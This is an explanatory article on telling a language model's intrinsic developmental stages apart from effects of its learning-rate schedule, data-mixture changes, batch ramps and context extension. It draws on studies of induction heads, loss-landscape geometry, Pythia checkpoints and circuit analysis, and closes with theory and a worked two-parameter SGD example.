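# Telling a language model's own developmental transitions from the effects of its learning-rate schedule and data changes

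## What a training run imposes on a model, and what a developmental stage is

Researchers who measure copies of a language model saved during training often find long periods of slow change separated by short bursts of fast change. They describe this pattern as a series of developmental stages, a term from biology. But the people who run the training also raise and lower the size of the updates, swap one body of text for another, enlarge the batches and lengthen the sequences. Any of these changes can cause a jump or bend in a measured curve that looks much like one that would have appeared anyway.

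### Pretraining, loss and checkpoints

Pretraining is the first and by far the longest part of training a language model. The model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each position gives every possible next token a probability. The loss measures how badly these predictions turn out:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

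Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $x_i$ for the $i$-th of $N$ tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A loss of 2.4 nats means that the model gives the token that actually follows a probability of about 9%, taking the geometric mean. In each step an optimiser computes, from a batch of text, a direction $u_s$ in which to move the parameters, and moves them:

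$$\theta_{s+1} = \theta_s - \eta_s\, u_s$$

The factor $\eta_s$ is the learning rate at step $s$, and the rule that sets it for every step is the learning-rate schedule.

Training loss is measured on the batches the model is learning from, while validation loss is measured on held-out text. Validation loss is therefore better for comparing two moments of a run, provided the held-out text stays the same. Texts differ greatly in how predictable they are. In *Daedalus-150M*, Koutsiaris (2026) broke down one small model's validation score by source and found 0.58 bits per byte on Python code against 1.08 on broadly filtered web text. If a run switches from web pages to code, its training loss falls at once, even though the model has not changed.

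A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one point in training. *Seq vs Seq* (2025), a suite of paired language models, comes with 236 checkpoints per model, one for every 8.5 billion tokens. Researchers can measure checkpoints long after the run has ended. They can also start a branch run, which resumes training from a checkpoint with one thing changed, and compare the result with the original run.

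### The learning-rate schedule

Most schedules open with a warmup, in which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak, because large updates to a freshly initialised network tend to destabilise it. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, collect the standard formulas. For a linear warmup of $W$ steps to a peak of $\eta_{\max}$:

$$\eta_s = \frac{s}{W}\,\eta_{\max}, \qquad 0 \le s \le W$$

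After warmup, cosine decay lowers the rate along half a cosine wave. With $s$ now counted from the end of warmup and $S$ the length of the decay:

$$\eta_s = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi s}{S}\right)$$

Warmup-stable-decay, or WSD, holds the rate at its peak until some late step $T$ and only then lowers it:

$$\eta_s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{s}{W}\,\eta_{\max} & s < W \\[4pt] \eta_{\max} & W \le s < T \\[2pt] f(s-T)\,\eta_{\max} & s \ge T \end{cases}$$

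The last part is the cooldown, which many papers call annealing. The function $f$ starts at 1 and falls, often in a straight line. A popular alternative, set out in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), is the "1-minus-square-root" form for a cooldown of $D$ steps:

$$f(s-T) = 1-\sqrt{\frac{s-T}{D}}$$

This form is steep at the start, halving the learning rate in the first quarter of the cooldown, whereas a straight line to zero would take half the cooldown. The same study also includes a simple branch run for each of eight configurations. Each run starts from a checkpoint in the stable phase and cools it down over roughly 20% as many steps as the stable phase took, with batch size, weight decay and context length unchanged.

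Cosine and WSD schedules make developmental stages hard to identify in different ways. A cosine schedule has no abrupt change after warmup, but its learning rate is never constant, so every trend in the loss curve reflects both learning and the falling rate. The rate at a given token count also depends on the planned length of the run. WSD holds the rate constant for most of the run and then starts to lower it, at which point loss usually drops quickly because smaller steps let the parameters settle instead of oscillating. These phases can be very long; *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 20-trillion-token run with 200 billion tokens of warmup and a cooldown over the final 5 trillion.

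### Changes to data, batch size and context

Operators seldom change the learning rate alone. Midtraining is a late part of pretraining on a smaller, curated mixture with more mathematics, code and question-answer text. The term is used loosely. Tu and colleagues note that some developers use it for adding multilingual and long-document data and others for a cooldown on better text, while *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and the final fine-tuning. Midtraining is so often paired with a cooldown that *ReMiT* (2026) describes the two as synchronised, with the data shift and the fast learning-rate decay starting together.

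A batch-size ramp increases the batch size, the amount of text used for each update, early in a run. Averaging over a larger batch reduces the noise in each update, which is also one effect of lowering the learning rate. Context extension lengthens the sequences the model processes at once. It usually comes with a change to the position encoding, the part of the network that represents each token's position, so the inputs to every attention layer change at a single training step.

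SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining run that combined several of these changes. The run trained a 688-billion-parameter model on about 8.2 trillion tokens. The token counts on the left are running totals calculated from the stage lengths.

| Tokens seen | What the operators did |
|---|---|
| 0 to 25 billion | Raised the learning rate linearly to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0 to 295 billion | Raised the batch from 2,048 to 16,384 sequences, in jumps of 2,048 |
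| up to 6.4 trillion | Held the rate constant on a broad mixture, with sequences of 4,096 tokens |
| 6.4 to 7.8 trillion | Lowered the rate along a cosine to 7 × 10⁻⁵; switched to harder, more strictly filtered text |
| 7.8 to 8.0 trillion | Lengthened sequences to 32K; multiplied the base of the position encoding by 100; switched data; warmed the rate up again from zero to 7 × 10⁻⁵ and lowered it to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
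| last 0.14 trillion | Lengthened sequences to 128K; switched data; warmed up once more and held 2.2 × 10⁻⁵; then introduced sparse attention |

The cooldown and both re-warmings each began with a new data mixture, so a boundary at 6.4 or 7.8 trillion tokens would have at least two possible causes. SK Telecom made the released base model by averaging the parameters of the last six checkpoints, so that model does not lie on this path. Some runs also have unplanned interventions, such as restarting from an earlier checkpoint after a loss spike (a sudden rise in training loss).

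### Boundaries, and three ways a schedule can be behind one

A stage boundary is a point in training where the level or trend of some measured property of the model changes markedly. The property may be the loss, a benchmark score, the curvature of the loss surface or the strength of some internal mechanism. This definition doesn't specify what causes the change, and neither does common usage. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), researchers apply "phase transition" to any abrupt change in a behaviour or metric of interest.

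The best-known example concerns induction heads, attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it then will come next. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2022 study of 34 transformers by Olsson and colleagues. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly at around 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and its gain from earlier context rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A suite with one checkpoint per 8.5 billion tokens would miss a change at that point. Other claims cover all of training. In *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues argue that a small language model's training breaks down into discrete stages, which they locate by measuring the geometry of the loss surface.

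An imposed change is anything the operators do to the run, such as restarting it or changing the learning rate, data mixture, batch size or context length. An intrinsic transition is a change in the model that would still occur, with the same content, under a range of other reasonable schedules and data orders. When a boundary between developmental stages appears close to an imposed change, that change may have created, shifted or revealed the boundary.

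The schedule *created* the boundary if the boundary exists only because of the imposed change. In that case, if the run continues with the old settings from a checkpoint just before the change, the boundary does not appear then or later.

A schedule can also *shift* a boundary that would have occurred anyway. The induction-head study reports that batch size affects when the heads emerge, and notes a similar effect on attention heads that track syntax. The transition then happens in every run, but the number of tokens before it depends partly on the operators' choices. Some papers therefore measure training progress by the cumulative learning rate, $\sum_{i \le s}\eta_i$, which they also call intrinsic time, instead of by tokens. A boundary that falls at different token counts in different runs may fall at the same value of this sum.

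The schedule can also *reveal* progress that the model had already made. At a high learning rate the parameters jitter, which can hide a slow improvement. A cooldown reduces the jitter, and the improvement appears all at once. This case is easy to confuse with a created boundary, because in both cases a branch run kept at the high rate shows no boundary. Starting cooldowns from several points along the plateau distinguishes the two. If the later cooldowns end at clearly lower loss, the model was learning throughout the plateau, and the timing of the drop reflects only when the operators started the cooldown.

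All three can contribute to the same boundary, and the explanation may differ between properties. For example, a cooldown could create a jump in curvature while revealing a benchmark gain from earlier in training.

Every update needs a step size, so there is no run without a learning-rate schedule to use as a comparison. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues for leaving out the decay entirely, but a constant rate is still a schedule, with its own effects on jitter and timing. A transition can therefore be called intrinsic only if it is robust across schedules, and such a claim is incomplete without a statement of which schedules and data orders it covers. It need not cover every schedule. Induction heads don't form at a learning rate close to zero, for example, but that isn't evidence that they are an effect of the schedule.

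The distinction matters most to people who want to use stages to find out what is inside a model. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) proposed a research programme to detect when structure changes during training and trace the change to a subset of the weights, so that evaluators know when and where to look. Ideally, developers could then stop a dangerous capability from forming, or abort the run. But if evaluators mistake the effect of a smaller step size for a stage boundary, they will examine the wrong checkpoint and search for a new mechanism that isn't there. The paper lists four ways the programme could fail, including transitions that are too rare or too frequent to be useful, but it does not list transitions that the operators cause.

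### Three loss curves

Daedalus-150M is a small English model that Koutsiaris trained on 59.9 billion tokens over 124,476 steps. It used a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, with a warmup of only 300 steps and a linear decay to zero over the final 45% of training. The training loss barely moved from about step 20,000 until the decay began at step 68,461, and an observer mistook this plateau for a stall. Koutsiaris reports the episode as a warning about reading loss curves, since the learning rate was at its peak throughout the plateau and a flat stretch is expected under this schedule.

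A comparison with a shorter run hints that the model was learning on the plateau. The shorter run, which had the same architecture and was stopped with its learning rate fully decayed after 5 billion tokens, reached 0.9104 bits per byte on held-out text. The full run, also fully decayed, reached 0.8685. Since both figures come from the end of a decay, the level of the learning rate does not explain the gap. The extra 55 billion tokens presumably do, and around 25 billion of those came during the plateau. This only weakly favours "revealed" over "created", because most of the other tokens came during the decay and the paper reports no cooldowns branched from early and late points of the plateau.

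In *MiniLingua*, Aksenova, Zverkov and colleagues (2025) describe training a one-billion-parameter model of the same name for 13 European languages. They held the learning rate at 0.0025 for 40,000 steps after warmup, cut it to 0.0005 when progress slowed, and lowered it linearly to zero over the last tenth of the run. In that last tenth they also raised the share of high-quality text to 30%. The loss dropped sharply, and they attribute the drop to the better text.

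Aksenova and colleagues do have evidence that the data mattered. In trial cooldowns with the languages in their usual proportions, a mixture with 10% high-quality data ended at a test loss of 2.30 and one with 30% at 2.16. Because every trial included a cooldown, this difference of 0.14 reflects the richer mixture but not the effect of the cooldown itself, which may have contributed as much or more. To credit the whole drop to the data, they would have needed a run with the new mixture and the old learning rate. A few other groups have made this kind of comparison, changing one factor at a time.

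The third case comes from *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026), which describes a Tamil-first model trained for 43.5 billion tokens at a constant learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and then for 6.5 billion more while the rate fell linearly to a tenth of that. At the step where the decay began, they also switched from 63 datasets to 27 and doubled the context from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. Five instruction datasets, absent until then, made up 23% of the new mixture. The training loss steps down at that point, but Kumaresan and colleagues write that the curve does not show how much each of the three changes contributed, because they were made at once.

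Validation loss is the usual remedy, but it isn't comparable between the stable and decay stages because they used different held-out sets. It was 2.441 at the end of the stable stage and 2.080 a thousand steps into the decay. The decay was linear over 12,398 steps, so the learning rate had fallen by only about 7% at that point. So small a cut seems unlikely to account for most of the 0.36 gap, and the new training text, the longer context and the change of held-out set are likelier sources. Over the rest of the decay, validation loss fell by another 0.18, to 1.903, on a single held-out set, but that drop still combines the effects of the falling learning rate and continued training on the new mixture.

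## Observation: stages reported in saved checkpoints, set against the schedule

Much of the evidence for developmental stages comes from people who did not train the models. They can choose any measure, but they can't change the schedule of a finished run. Groups that train their own models often use only one schedule too. Without varying the schedule, both groups can only compare the steps at which stage boundaries fall with the steps at which the operators changed something.

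### Induction heads

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) saved dozens of snapshots of each model they trained and tracked two measures. To find induction heads, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. Word statistics don't help predict random tokens, so a head that helps predict the repeat must be copying.

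The other measure is of in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues subtract the loss on the 50th token of a passage from the loss on the 500th. The score is negative when the model predicts better with more preceding text.

Early in training, the induction heads form and the in-context learning score drops within the same short window, which also appears as a bump in the training loss. Olsson and colleagues report that no scheduled change in the runs coincided with this window. That rules out the simplest external cause, a change the operators made at that moment. It is weaker evidence against slow influences, since a longer warmup could delay the window without ending near it.

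The one-layer models showed no such change. An induction head needs an attention head in an earlier layer to copy information about the previous token into each position, so a one-layer model can't form one. If the one-layer models had the same schedule as the others, the schedule alone was not enough to produce the bump. Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, an intervention discussed later with the other experiments.

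### Five stages from the geometry of the loss

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the geometric approach mentioned earlier to a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile, a public collection of English text.

The measure is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Take a minimum $w^*$ of the loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

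$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\big)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC; $c$ and $m$ are constants of the particular minimum. With one parameter $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the values of $w$ that keep the loss within $\epsilon$ of its minimum span $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. With a loss of $w^4$, which is flatter around the minimum, they span $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda$ is lower, at 1/4. Roughly speaking, the LLC rises as the model comes to depend on more of its parameters having particular values.

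Nobody can compute the volume for a real network. Hoogland and colleagues instead let a sampler wander near a checkpoint, with a penalty for straying, and record how far the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\big)$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ samples and $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss.

The reason to expect stages comes from Bayesian statistics. For a statistical model with $n$ samples, the probability concentrates on the region of parameters where $n\ell + \lambda \log n$ is smallest. Suppose region 1 is simple but has a higher loss and region 2 is complex but has a lower one. The balance tips from region 1 to region 2 when

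$$n(\ell_1 - \ell_2) = (\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)\log n$$

For a loss gap of 0.01 nats and an LLC gap of 10, that happens at about 9,100 samples. So a sudden change can occur without the operators changing anything. But the formula does not include the learning rate, and Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the link between this Bayesian process and ordinary training is not yet understood. The theory makes intrinsic transitions plausible but does not predict at which training step they should occur.

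They find the stage boundaries by smoothing the LLC curve and marking its plateaus, where the slope against the logarithm of training time is close to zero. This gives five stages. In the first, the model learns which token tends to follow which, and in the second it learns common longer sequences. Heads that attend to the previous token form in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, when the in-context learning score drops. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) studies the same model and puts the end of the first stage at step 900, the third at 9,000 and the fourth at 17,500, in a run of 50,000 steps.

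Hoogland and colleagues draw these boundaries from the LLC curve alone, so the schedule plays no part in the method. A plateau is nevertheless a good choice of boundary for the present purpose. Measured against cumulative learning rate $\tau$ instead of steps $s$, the slope of the curve becomes

$$\frac{d\lambda}{d\tau} = \frac{1}{\eta_s}\,\frac{d\lambda}{ds}$$

If one side is zero, so is the other. A schedule that only speeds training up or slows it down can therefore move an exact plateau but can't create or remove one. But plateaus in practice are approximate, and a very small learning rate flattens every curve, so the start of a warmup and the end of a decay can both look like plateaus. The learning rate also changes how far the parameters fluctuate above the valley floor, while the LLC is defined only at a minimum. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training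 by keeping the sampler close to the checkpoint, which is reassuring but doesn't show whether the learning rate affects the level of the estimate.

The order of the stages is better evidence of the model's own development than their timing. Induction heads use the output of previous-token heads, so the fourth stage has to follow the third whatever the schedule. Training runs with other seeds divided into similar stages.

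The early part of this order also holds in much larger models. Across more than 1,400 checkpoints from three architectures (transformers, Mamba and RWKV), with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the probabilities that models give to words pass through the same phases, overfitting to the statistics of longer and longer word sequences as training goes on. Three quantities account for up to 98% of the variance in word-level behaviour: a word's frequency, its probability given the few words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context. The pattern also holds for two different training corpora, so a single architecture or body of text is unlikely to cause the phases. This is weaker evidence against the schedule as the cause, because models with very different designs can still share the usual warmup followed by a decay.

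### A phase that coincides with warmup

In one case the coincidence with the schedule is plain, and the researchers named the phase after it. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured two families of open models, OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI and Pythia from EleutherAI. They fed each checkpoint a set of texts, took the vector that the last layer computes for the final token of each, and asked how many directions these vectors fill. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along the $i$-th principal direction, then

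$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The measure equals $d$ when variance is spread evenly over $d$ directions and 1 when it all lies along a single direction. A second measure records how steeply the variance falls from one direction to the next.

Loss declines almost steadily in these runs, but the geometry of the models' representations reverses direction twice. In the phase Li and colleagues call warmup, as the learning rate rises, the representations collapse onto a few directions and the models produce repetitive text. In the "entropy-seeking" phase that follows, the representations spread out again by a factor of two or three, while the models' predictions come to match the short word sequences in the training data. In the "compression-seeking" phase, the variance concentrates in fewer directions again, and the models make most of their gain on TriviaQA, a set of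 factual questions.

The collapse could be an effect of the rising learning rate. It could also be what any network does first, since a model that has learned only word frequencies makes nearly the same prediction everywhere. Li and colleagues support the second explanation with small mathematical models, in which the phases arise when token frequencies are skewed and the representation has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. They also checked that the pattern survives changes in the number of texts, their length, the dataset and the layer, but these checks changed only the measurement, not the training run. Doubling the warmup would be a better test. If the collapse still ended at the same token count, the warmup could not be setting its length.

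The later phases don't match any obvious change in the schedule, because the learning rate falls slowly throughout them. The number of later phases is also not fixed. Li and colleagues see what may be further rounds of expansion and compression late in the OLMo 2 7B run.

### Worked example: warmup in Pythia

Pythia shows how much a warmup can obscure, because its training details are public and so many groups have used it. Each run has 143,000 steps with a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens per step. The published configuration sets the warmup to 1% of the run:

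$$0.01 \times 143{,}000 = 1{,}430 \text{ steps} \approx 3.0 \text{ billion tokens}$$

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) puts the end of warmup at around step 2,000. That fits the calculation if the figure refers to the first checkpoint after warmup ends. The suite has checkpoints at initialisation, at each power of two up to step 512, and every 1,000 steps from step 1,000. Twelve of the 154 checkpoints fall within warmup.

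The next table compares these checkpoints with the transitions that van der Wal and colleagues report. The cumulative learning rate is measured in steps at the peak rate. Parameter states are groups of similar checkpoints, which van der Wal and colleagues found by fitting a statistical model with five hidden states to summary statistics of the weights.

| Step | Tokens (billions) | Learning rate, % of peak | Cumulative learning rate | Reported nearby |
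|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.27 | 9 | 6 | Gender agreement and a preference for male words appear between steps 100 and 1,000 |
| 512 | 1.1 | 36 | 92 | |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 70 | 350 | Answers to benchmark questions stop being random; linguistic information starts to appear in the representations |
| 2,000 | 4.2 | 100 | 1,285 | Representations shift fastest; the 160M model leaves its first parameter state |
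| 5,000 | 10.5 | 100 | 4,280 | The 14M, 31M and 70M models leave their first parameter state, at 5,000 to 7,000 |

Everything in the first four rows overlaps with the warmup or with the gap between checkpoints in which the warmup ends. The same is true of induction heads. The range given earlier for their appearance, 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, corresponds to steps 1,190 to 2,380, and the learning rate peaks between two checkpoints in that range. No analysis of Pythia alone can separate any of these transitions from the warmup, because the warmup ends at the same step in every run. For induction heads, the evidence has to come from other models, such as those of Olsson and colleagues.

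In this part of the run, it matters whether progress is measured in tokens or cumulative learning rate. From step 1,000 to step 2,000, the token count doubles, but the cumulative learning rate grows by a factor of 3.7. A change that looks abrupt when plotted against tokens may therefore look gradual when plotted against cumulative learning rate, which reflects how far the parameters could have moved. Quantization error from saving parameters at reduced precision is another hazard in public checkpoints.

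The transitions at steps 5,000 to 7,000 are harder to attribute to the learning-rate schedule. By then the rate has been at or near its peak for thousands of steps and has fallen by less than 1%. The warmup may have delayed these transitions, but no change in the schedule coincides with them.

Of these measures, the speed at which representations change is the most likely to reflect the schedule directly. Van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers on the representations at each checkpoint and measured the angle between classifiers from consecutive checkpoints. The angle rises until about step 1,000, stays level until about step 10,000 and then declines to around 20 degrees by the end of training. They note that it roughly follows the learning rate, and also interpret the decline as a sign that representations become more stable. Both can be true, but a model trained with smaller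 steps will change less between two checkpoints even if its representations have not settled.

### The long cosine decay

After the warmup, the only imposed change left in a Pythia run is the cosine decay, which is gradual and so has no single step to compare with a boundary. The closest substitute is the point of steepest decline, halfway through the decay at about step 72,000. The smaller Pythia models move from their third parameter state to their fourth between steps 58,000 and 73,000. This overlap is suggestive at most, since a boundary could easily fall near the middle of a run by chance. The timing of the transitions is also less certain than it looks, because van der Wal and colleagues place two of the four between steps 1,000 and 10,000 in their text, but the averages in their table put the second at 18,000 to 42,000 and the third at 58,000 to 73,000.

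Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, do compare their measure with the learning rate. They studied 18 configurations from the Pythia and PolyPythias suites. For an update $\Delta_t$ from parameters $\theta_t$, they define the contribution as the reduction in squared distance to the final parameters $\theta^*$:

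$$2\Delta_t^{\top}(\theta^* - \theta_t) - \lVert\Delta_t\rVert^2$$

One study uses saved checkpoints to estimate how much each training example contributes to the model's path toward its final state. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the mean contribution rises until about step 40,000 and then falls. No more than about 1% of examples push the model away from its final state before step 70,000, but 8 to 10% do near the end. Literary texts align best with the path early in training, and scientific and technical texts align best later.

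Nishida and colleagues find "no simple one-to-one relationship" between learning rate and contribution. The rise in contribution before step 40,000 supports this. Larger steps can't explain it, because the rate had by then dropped roughly 15% from its peak. The later decline is less clear, because smaller steps reduce the contribution directly, and noise in each update matters more as the remaining distance shrinks. The final parameters also depend on the schedule, since a run with a different decay would have ended somewhere else. The shift from literary to technical text is harder to explain by step size, because every example in a batch has the same learning rate.

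### What fifty runs can and can't exclude

PolyPythias addresses a different concern, that the results of a single training run may be due to chance. Van der Wal and colleagues trained each of five Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine more times, for a total of fifty runs including the originals. Each new run has its own initial parameters and its own arrangement of text into batches.

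Accuracy starts to rise at about the same step across runs, and representations follow similar trajectories. For four of the five model sizes, the point at which models change parameter state varies between seeds by at most about 3,500 steps. If a boundary appears in all ten runs, an accident of initialisation or data order is not a plausible explanation.

All fifty runs have the same warmup, cosine shape and number of steps, so a boundary created by the schedule would appear in every run, as would an intrinsic transition. Agreement between seeds therefore does little to favour either explanation. Very close agreement may even point to the schedule. All the seeds of the 160M model leave their first state at step 2,000, the first checkpoint after the learning rate stops rising. Some variation could be hidden because the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, but chance events inside a network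 seldom line up so closely across seeds.

Comparing model sizes doesn't help much either, since the warmup ends at the same step in all the models. Van der Wal and colleagues note similar phases in text encoders and in LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. Those comparisons are more useful because the models come from other training setups, but they don't show which modelling or data decisions produce the phases.

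Two runs are evidence against the idea that the parameter states merely track the schedule. Seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model had loss spikes and sudden drops in accuracy. They entered one state early, never moved on to the usual next state, and later returned to states they had already left. These departures began long before their benchmark scores fell. Both runs had the same schedule as the eight healthy runs, so the schedule alone doesn't determine the sequence of states. It may still determine the timing when training goes well.

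### A circuit that mattered less after the cooldown

Warmup is not the only part of a run where this problem arises. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, followed circuits through the training of OLMo-2 1B. A circuit here is a set of attention heads and feed-forward layers that matter for a task. They scored the model's 272 components on each example, kept the top $K$ percent, and took as the task's circuit the components that recur in at least 95% of examples. They then removed the circuit and compared the damage with that from removing an equally large random set:

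$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random set} - \text{accuracy without circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

One task was to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to". From 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage at about 4 trillion, the circuit for this task had a necessity of 50 to 70%, with $K$ at 30. Li and Subramani then measured two versions of the model that had each gone through a final run of about 51 billion tokens, and found that necessity had fallen to between 9 and 13%.

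The drop is large, and it follows a stretch of training about one eightieth as long as the main stage. The final runs used a curated data mixture and a decaying learning rate together, so either or both could have caused the drop, and it doesn't by itself show that the model reorganised how it does the task. Comparing the two final runs can't separate these causes, because both runs made both changes. Benchmark scores jumped at the same boundary, from 38 to 98% on multiple-choice questions about colours and from 2 to 37% on addition. Li and Subramani think the new data is the likely reason, but the decaying learning rate could also explain these jumps.

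The measure also complicates the comparison, because necessity can fall even when removing the circuit does as much harm as before. Suppose the intact model scores 100%, the model without a random set of components 90% and the model without the circuit 30%. Necessity is then 60%. If removing a random set later leaves only 40%, necessity falls to 10%, though the score without the circuit is still 30%. Li and Subramani warn that this small model is sensitive to random removals. They also identified the circuit anew at each checkpoint, and the examples shared fewer components after the final runs, so the figures before and after refer to different sets of components. A branch run with the old data and the same decay would show how much the learning rate contributed, but only if the random control stayed comparable.

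### How discrete the phases are

Many of these phases may be divisions of a smooth process. The main phases in PolyPythias run from 1,000 to 10,000 steps and from 10,000 to 100,000, boundaries that match the gridlines of a logarithmic axis. Van der Wal and colleagues describe the later phase as the one with the most improvement, yet they also place most of the learning in the earlier one. They fixed the number of parameter states at five, and in the 14M model the final four last 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps. Cutting a steady drift into pieces might produce similarly equal segments. However, a standard statistical criterion also favoured a number close to five.

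Hoogland and colleagues accept part of this objection, since they expect changes in larger models to be more gradual, with brief pauses in between. They argue that a division is justified if other measurements change along with it, and most of their five stages do coincide with a separately measured change in structure or behaviour. The induction-head transition meets the same criterion. A transition can also be intrinsic without being sudden.

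Gradual phases, however, are harder to distinguish from effects of the learning-rate schedule. A smooth cosine schedule is a poor explanation for a sharp break in the middle of a run but a much better one for a gradual change over tens of thousands of steps. Most of the phases reported after warmup are gradual.

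## Theory: how the learning rate alone can bend a loss curve

Saved checkpoints can show that a stage boundary falls close to a change in the learning-rate schedule, but they rarely show whether the schedule change was enough to cause it. In a mathematical model of training, a researcher can change only the learning rate and observe the effect on the loss. Several such models reproduce the typical loss curve of a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) run, which is nearly flat for most of training and then falls steeply, even though the models contain nothing resembling a developmental stage.

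### A river at the bottom of a valley

The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape over the parameters. In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) conjecture that the pretraining landscape is a deep valley with steep sides and a river running gently downhill along the bottom. Lasting progress means moving downstream. The loss at any moment is the sum of the river's height at the nearest point, which they call the river component, and the parameters' height above the river, which they call the hill component.

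Each batch of text gives a slightly wrong estimate of the downhill direction. These errors push the parameters up the valley sides, and the slope pulls them back. At a high learning rate the pushes are large, so the parameters bounce from side to side well above the river. They also move downstream quickly, because the learning rate scales that movement too. The loss curve shows only the sum of the river's height and the parameters' height above it. If the second is large, it can hide steady progress downstream.

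When the cooldown starts, the pushes shrink, the parameters sink towards the river and the loss drops. The account also explains why a WSD run usually has a higher loss than a cosine run during its plateau but often a lower one at the end, since it spends longer at the peak learning rate.

### What the theorems assume and prove

Formally, a river is a curve on which the gradient points along the direction of least curvature, as described by the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss). Wen and colleagues assume that the loss is smooth, that it curves much more sharply in every other direction, and that the river turns slowly.

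They prove that, without noise, the parameters approach the river and then follow it. After $k$ steps at rate $\eta$, the parameters have moved about as far as a continuous flow down the river would in time $\eta k$, so doubling the learning rate roughly doubles the progress per step.

The results with noise need stronger assumptions. The river must be perfectly straight, the noise must act only across it, and the learning rate must be small. For $d$ parameters and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each steep direction, the expected loss after $k$ steps is then approximately

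$$\underbrace{L_{\text{river}}\Big(\sum_{i<k}\eta_i\Big)}_{\text{how far downstream}} + \underbrace{\frac{d-1}{2}\,\eta_k\,\sigma^2}_{\text{height above the river}}$$

For a constant rate, this holds up to a small error. For a cooldown, the proof gives only an upper bound, and only for one decay shape, in which the rate falls roughly as one over the number of steps. Progress along the river depends on the sum of all learning rates so far, while the hill component depends on the current rate. Cutting the rate therefore lowers the loss even if the parameters hardly move along the river.

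A long cooldown still adds a lot to the sum, because a linear decay to zero contributes half as much as the same number of steps at full rate. In the Daedalus-150M run described earlier, the decay took up 45% of training and increased the sum by 41%. If the sum is the right measure for that run's optimiser, the decay did much more than remove noise.

Wen and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the results for noisy training extend to a curved river, and they support this with a small simulation. Real training also has noise along the river, and probably many flat directions instead of one. The theorems show what a schedule can do in this kind of landscape, but whether language models have such a landscape has to be tested empirically.

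### Two directions, worked through

A loss with two parameters is enough to show the effect:

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac12 x^2 + \tfrac12(0.001)\,y^2$$

The steep direction $x$ has curvature 1 and receives random noise $g$ of variance 1 in every gradient. The slow direction $y$ has curvature 0.001 and no noise. One step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimiser, changes $x$ to $(1-\eta)x + \eta g$. Once the jitter has settled, its variance $v$ is the same before and after a step:

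$$v = (1-\eta)^2 v + \eta^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \frac{\eta}{2-\eta}$$

The average loss from jitter is half of this, $\eta/(2(2-\eta))$, which is 0.026 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.0025 at 0.01. For small rates it is close to $\eta/4$. The theorem's hill term would give $\eta/2$, about twice the exact value, but both are proportional to the learning rate.

In the slow direction, each step at rate 0.01 removes 0.001% of the remaining distance to the minimum, so 200 steps cover 0.2% of it. Suppose $y$ starts 10 units from the minimum and the run has been at rate 0.1 long enough for the jitter to settle.

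| Continuation | Distance covered in the slow direction | Loss from jitter | Loss from the slow direction | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0% | 0.026 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| 200 steps at 0.1 | 2.0% | 0.026 | 0.048 | 0.074 |
| 200 steps at 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.003 | 0.050 | 0.053 |
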